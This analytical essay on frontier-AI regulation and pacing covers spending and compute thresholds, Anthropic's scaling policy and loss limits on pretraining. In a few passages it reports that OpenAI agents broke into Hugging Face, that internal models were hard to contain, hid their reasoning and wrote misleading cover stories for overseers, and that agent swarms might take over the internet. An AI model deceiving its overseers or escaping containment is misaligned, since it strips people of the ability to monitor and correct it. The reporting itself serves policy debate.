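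In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws should regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. A law could, for example, apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever architecture it uses. Unlike a rule triggered by a model's release, such a law would cover dangerous work done before a model is finished and models used only inside the company.

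Unlike a revenue test, a spending test could cover a company that had raised several billion dollars to look for a new design, as Safe Superintelligence has, before it sold anything. But the spending test would not cover the start-up in the example. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and at the same rate the start-up's run would cost about $8.5 million. Even if failed experiments and salaries multiplied this by ten, the total would be less than a tenth of the limit.

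A low spending threshold would cover more entrants but also many companies that do nothing dangerous, such as makers of driverless cars or software for reading medical scans. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also leaves lawmakers to decide what covered companies must do, and a company working on a novel design may not yet know which risks to assess.

The two remedies would work better together, because a spending test covers rich companies that keep their models private, and a capability test covers cheap models once people can use them. A law with both tests would still miss a company that spent little and released nothing, like the small team that Byrnes imagines. Regulators would then have to rely on employees willing to warn them. SB 53 protects such employees only if they work for a developer above the compute threshold, and the amended RAISE Act dropped its protections for them.

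### What Congress might do

Federal proposals could make these gaps harder to close. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before release. It would apply to developers whatever their revenue, but it defines an advanced system by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws, so it would not cover the start-up's model either. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

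The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 was a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal. Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Cooley reports that the White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so with a fixed compute threshold, California and New York might no longer be able to extend their own rules to more efficient models. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could change its scope.

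## Whether caution costs the leading developers their position

Safety laws cover today's leaders more fully than they would cover an entrant with a more efficient design. The leaders also sometimes choose to delay training, hold models back or turn customers away as a precaution, which is a far greater burden than paperwork. A rival that takes none of these precautions could overtake them without any technical advance.

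### What a pause costs

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

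Suppose a leader at 27 hours stops improving its models, while a rival three months behind carries on along the trend. The rival starts at

27 × 2^(−3/3.6) ≈ 15 hours

| Months since the leader stopped | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 3.6 | 27 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 | 27 hours | 48 hours |

If the leader pauses for 3.6 months, it misses one doubling, which would have taken it to 54 hours. If it pauses for six months and then resumes at its old speed, it will be three months behind.

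A leading developer can keep its lead much longer by slowing down than by stopping. If the leader improves at a fraction f of its rival's speed, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − f) months. A three-month lead therefore lasts six months at half the rival's speed and thirty months at 90% of it. Most routine safety work is more like a small slowdown than a stop, and engineers can often reduce it further. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that filters to block requests for help with weapons added about 24% to the cost of running a model. A year later, they had a version that added about 1%.

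An architecture shift would bring back some of these costs. The cheaper filters partly read the model's internal activations, so Anthropic would have to rebuild them for a network that computed differently. If a careful developer spent four months rebuilding its filters, refusal training and monitoring before releasing a new design, a careless rival would gain slightly more than one doubling. The careful developer could release sooner by using filters that read only the text, but these cost more to run.

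The arithmetic applies to a company that stops making better models. Anthropic paused only general release in November 2026, so its technical lead could last a long time.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models and a pause in training if those safeguards weren't ready. It allowed the company to loosen these rules in response to someone else's behaviour only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

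The October 2024 version widened this exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge that risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause even if its rivals didn't. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

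In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin sees this as one sign that Anthropic is drifting from its mission. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to go with the policy, and that the framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic is partly right, because a developer three months ahead can't stop alone for half a year and keep its lead. But a promise to stop only if others do gives no developer a reason to stop first, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough. To its credit, the company paused releases in November even though it no longer had a pledge to pause alone.

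Calvin also criticised a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, he writes that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic would lose less by falling to second place than the comment implies, and it has room to be more cautious than it now promises in its policy.

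### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every developer slow down, so that none would have to give up its place. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

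Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some such agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects authoritarian states to continue.

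The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more skeptical, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei may be sincere, but an equal slowdown suits whoever is ahead. If all the leading developers halved their speed, the leader in the example would keep its advantage of 27 hours to 15, and its rival would need six months instead of three to get from 15 hours to 27.

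A company outside the agreement would be a greater threat to the leaders' position. If the leaders worked at half speed for a year, an entrant that started nine months behind and worked at full speed would end the year three months behind.

Rivals also need to know that everyone is complying, but the information that would prove compliance is often what competitors most want. A committee of British MPs asked about the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said it couldn't share the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

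Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think slowing down is no longer enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for their overseers. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

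The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how widespread these views are. But the companies didn't dispute the main point in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is better evidence than a delayed release that caution can weaken a developer's position, because it reduced the company's technical lead.

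### A limit on pretraining loss

Developers who want to slow down together need something to measure. Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, and equals the natural logarithm of perplexity. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. In the 2020 paper that made this widely known, ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11%.

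Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, although this showed competitors where OpenAI stood. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The faster trend is less than a year old. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small.

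In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki's central proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The milestone for crossing a limit might be a successor to reading the chain of thought. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which capabilities.

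A loss limit has an advantage over the compute thresholds in today's laws, because a good language model would have a low loss even if it took little computation to train.

A limit on capability would erase the leader's advantage even if every developer complied. If the leader reaches the limit in January, a rival reaches it in April, and the industry meets the safety milestone for lifting it in July, both developers would resume from the same level of capability. Slowing every developer equally would preserve the lead.

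*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) urged Anthropic to follow OpenAI's example. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when Kaplan, its chief science officer, released its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

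Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, based on a score that combines many tests. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
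| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable. The loss of OpenAI's models also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far better.

Developers could also easily raise a model's measured perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

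Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 125 has 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would mostly fix this if every company used the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily supply.

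They favour a loss limit despite these flaws, as a starting point the industry could improve. But they doubt it would be enough, because today's pretrained models may already be capable enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

### Systems with no pretraining loss

Whether a loss limit would work for a new architecture depends on whether the system predicts text. Hybrids and looped models do, so developers can measure their loss in the usual way, but they can only estimate the loss of text-diffusion models. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company switches to filling in masked words or predicting several tokens at once, since it may be unclear whether that counts as evading the limit.

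A world model like V-JEPA 2 doesn't assign probabilities to words, so it has no language-modeling loss. A regulator could measure how well it predicts video, but nobody knows which score would correspond to a dangerous language model. A system that learned continuously might have a poor loss when its developer first measured it, then become very capable after a few months of learning on the job. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm might never go through pretraining.

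Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most planned laws on frontier AI assumed progress would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. A loss limit relies on much the same assumption.

An agreed limit on large pretraining runs might even encourage the search for a new architecture. Researchers who couldn't use a better recipe in a large run would still have time to look for one in small experiments. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate unused improvements and advance very quickly once the limit ended, or that someone could steal those improvements. An entrant that hadn't signed the agreement could use its improvements in a large run without waiting for the limit to end.

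Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would work better across architectures because testers can judge all of them from what a system does, though a system that controls robots would need new tests.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. Auditors would check how each company uses its chips, without measuring its models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year. The cap would apply whatever kind of network the chips were training. But it would restrict the leaders' experiments with new designs, while a small team that needed little compute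 could continue as before.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Amodei thinks caution also brings commercial benefits. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. This helps the industry, but Anthropic loses some of its advantage each time a rival copies a practice.

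The evidence on hiring favours cautious developers, but other causes may explain it. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that safety had come second to products. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But Google DeepMind had kept 78% without Anthropic's reputation for safety, and fast-growing companies also attract people for financial reasons. A reputation for safety can also make staff harder to keep. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that their executives would choose profit over safety, and people who joined for the mission are the most likely to leave over that.

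Sales are harder to interpret. In a 2024 survey of American companies by Menlo Ventures, 46% of those that had switched models gave security and safety as a reason, 44% price and 42% performance. But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and "security and safety" includes protecting a company's data, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in a quarter when its models were relatively weak. Trust could explain that growth, but so could habit or long contracts. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) calls the company's safety stance its "strongest differentiator", but also its "biggest constraint" because customers increasingly want fewer limits.

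The best-documented conflict over those limits was with the American government. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's sales to defence contractors. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Meanwhile, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

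Safety commitments clearly didn't earn this government's trust. But the contract's full value was only about 1.2% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, and the company kept growing despite the dispute. Amodei says Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to sell to companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also lists delaying the Mythos model and running strict filters against biological weapons as costly choices. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a lot, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Anthropic could afford all of them while its models were close to the best. Turning down the same customers would harm the company much more after a rival had introduced a better architecture.

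Safety skills might be most valuable at that point, because a new design would probably fail in unfamiliar ways. A bank wouldn't use a system that learned from its staff every night unless it had good evidence that the safeguards would hold. A developer that could test every update cheaply might be the first to sell such a system to businesses, even if another company had invented it. There is an encouraging precedent in OpenAI's preference training, which made models both safer and more useful. But Google held back its chatbot Meena, and millions of people later used one from OpenAI that still made things up. A safety-focused developer would therefore have a better chance with customers such as banks, which lose money when a system makes mistakes, than with people who just want to try something new.
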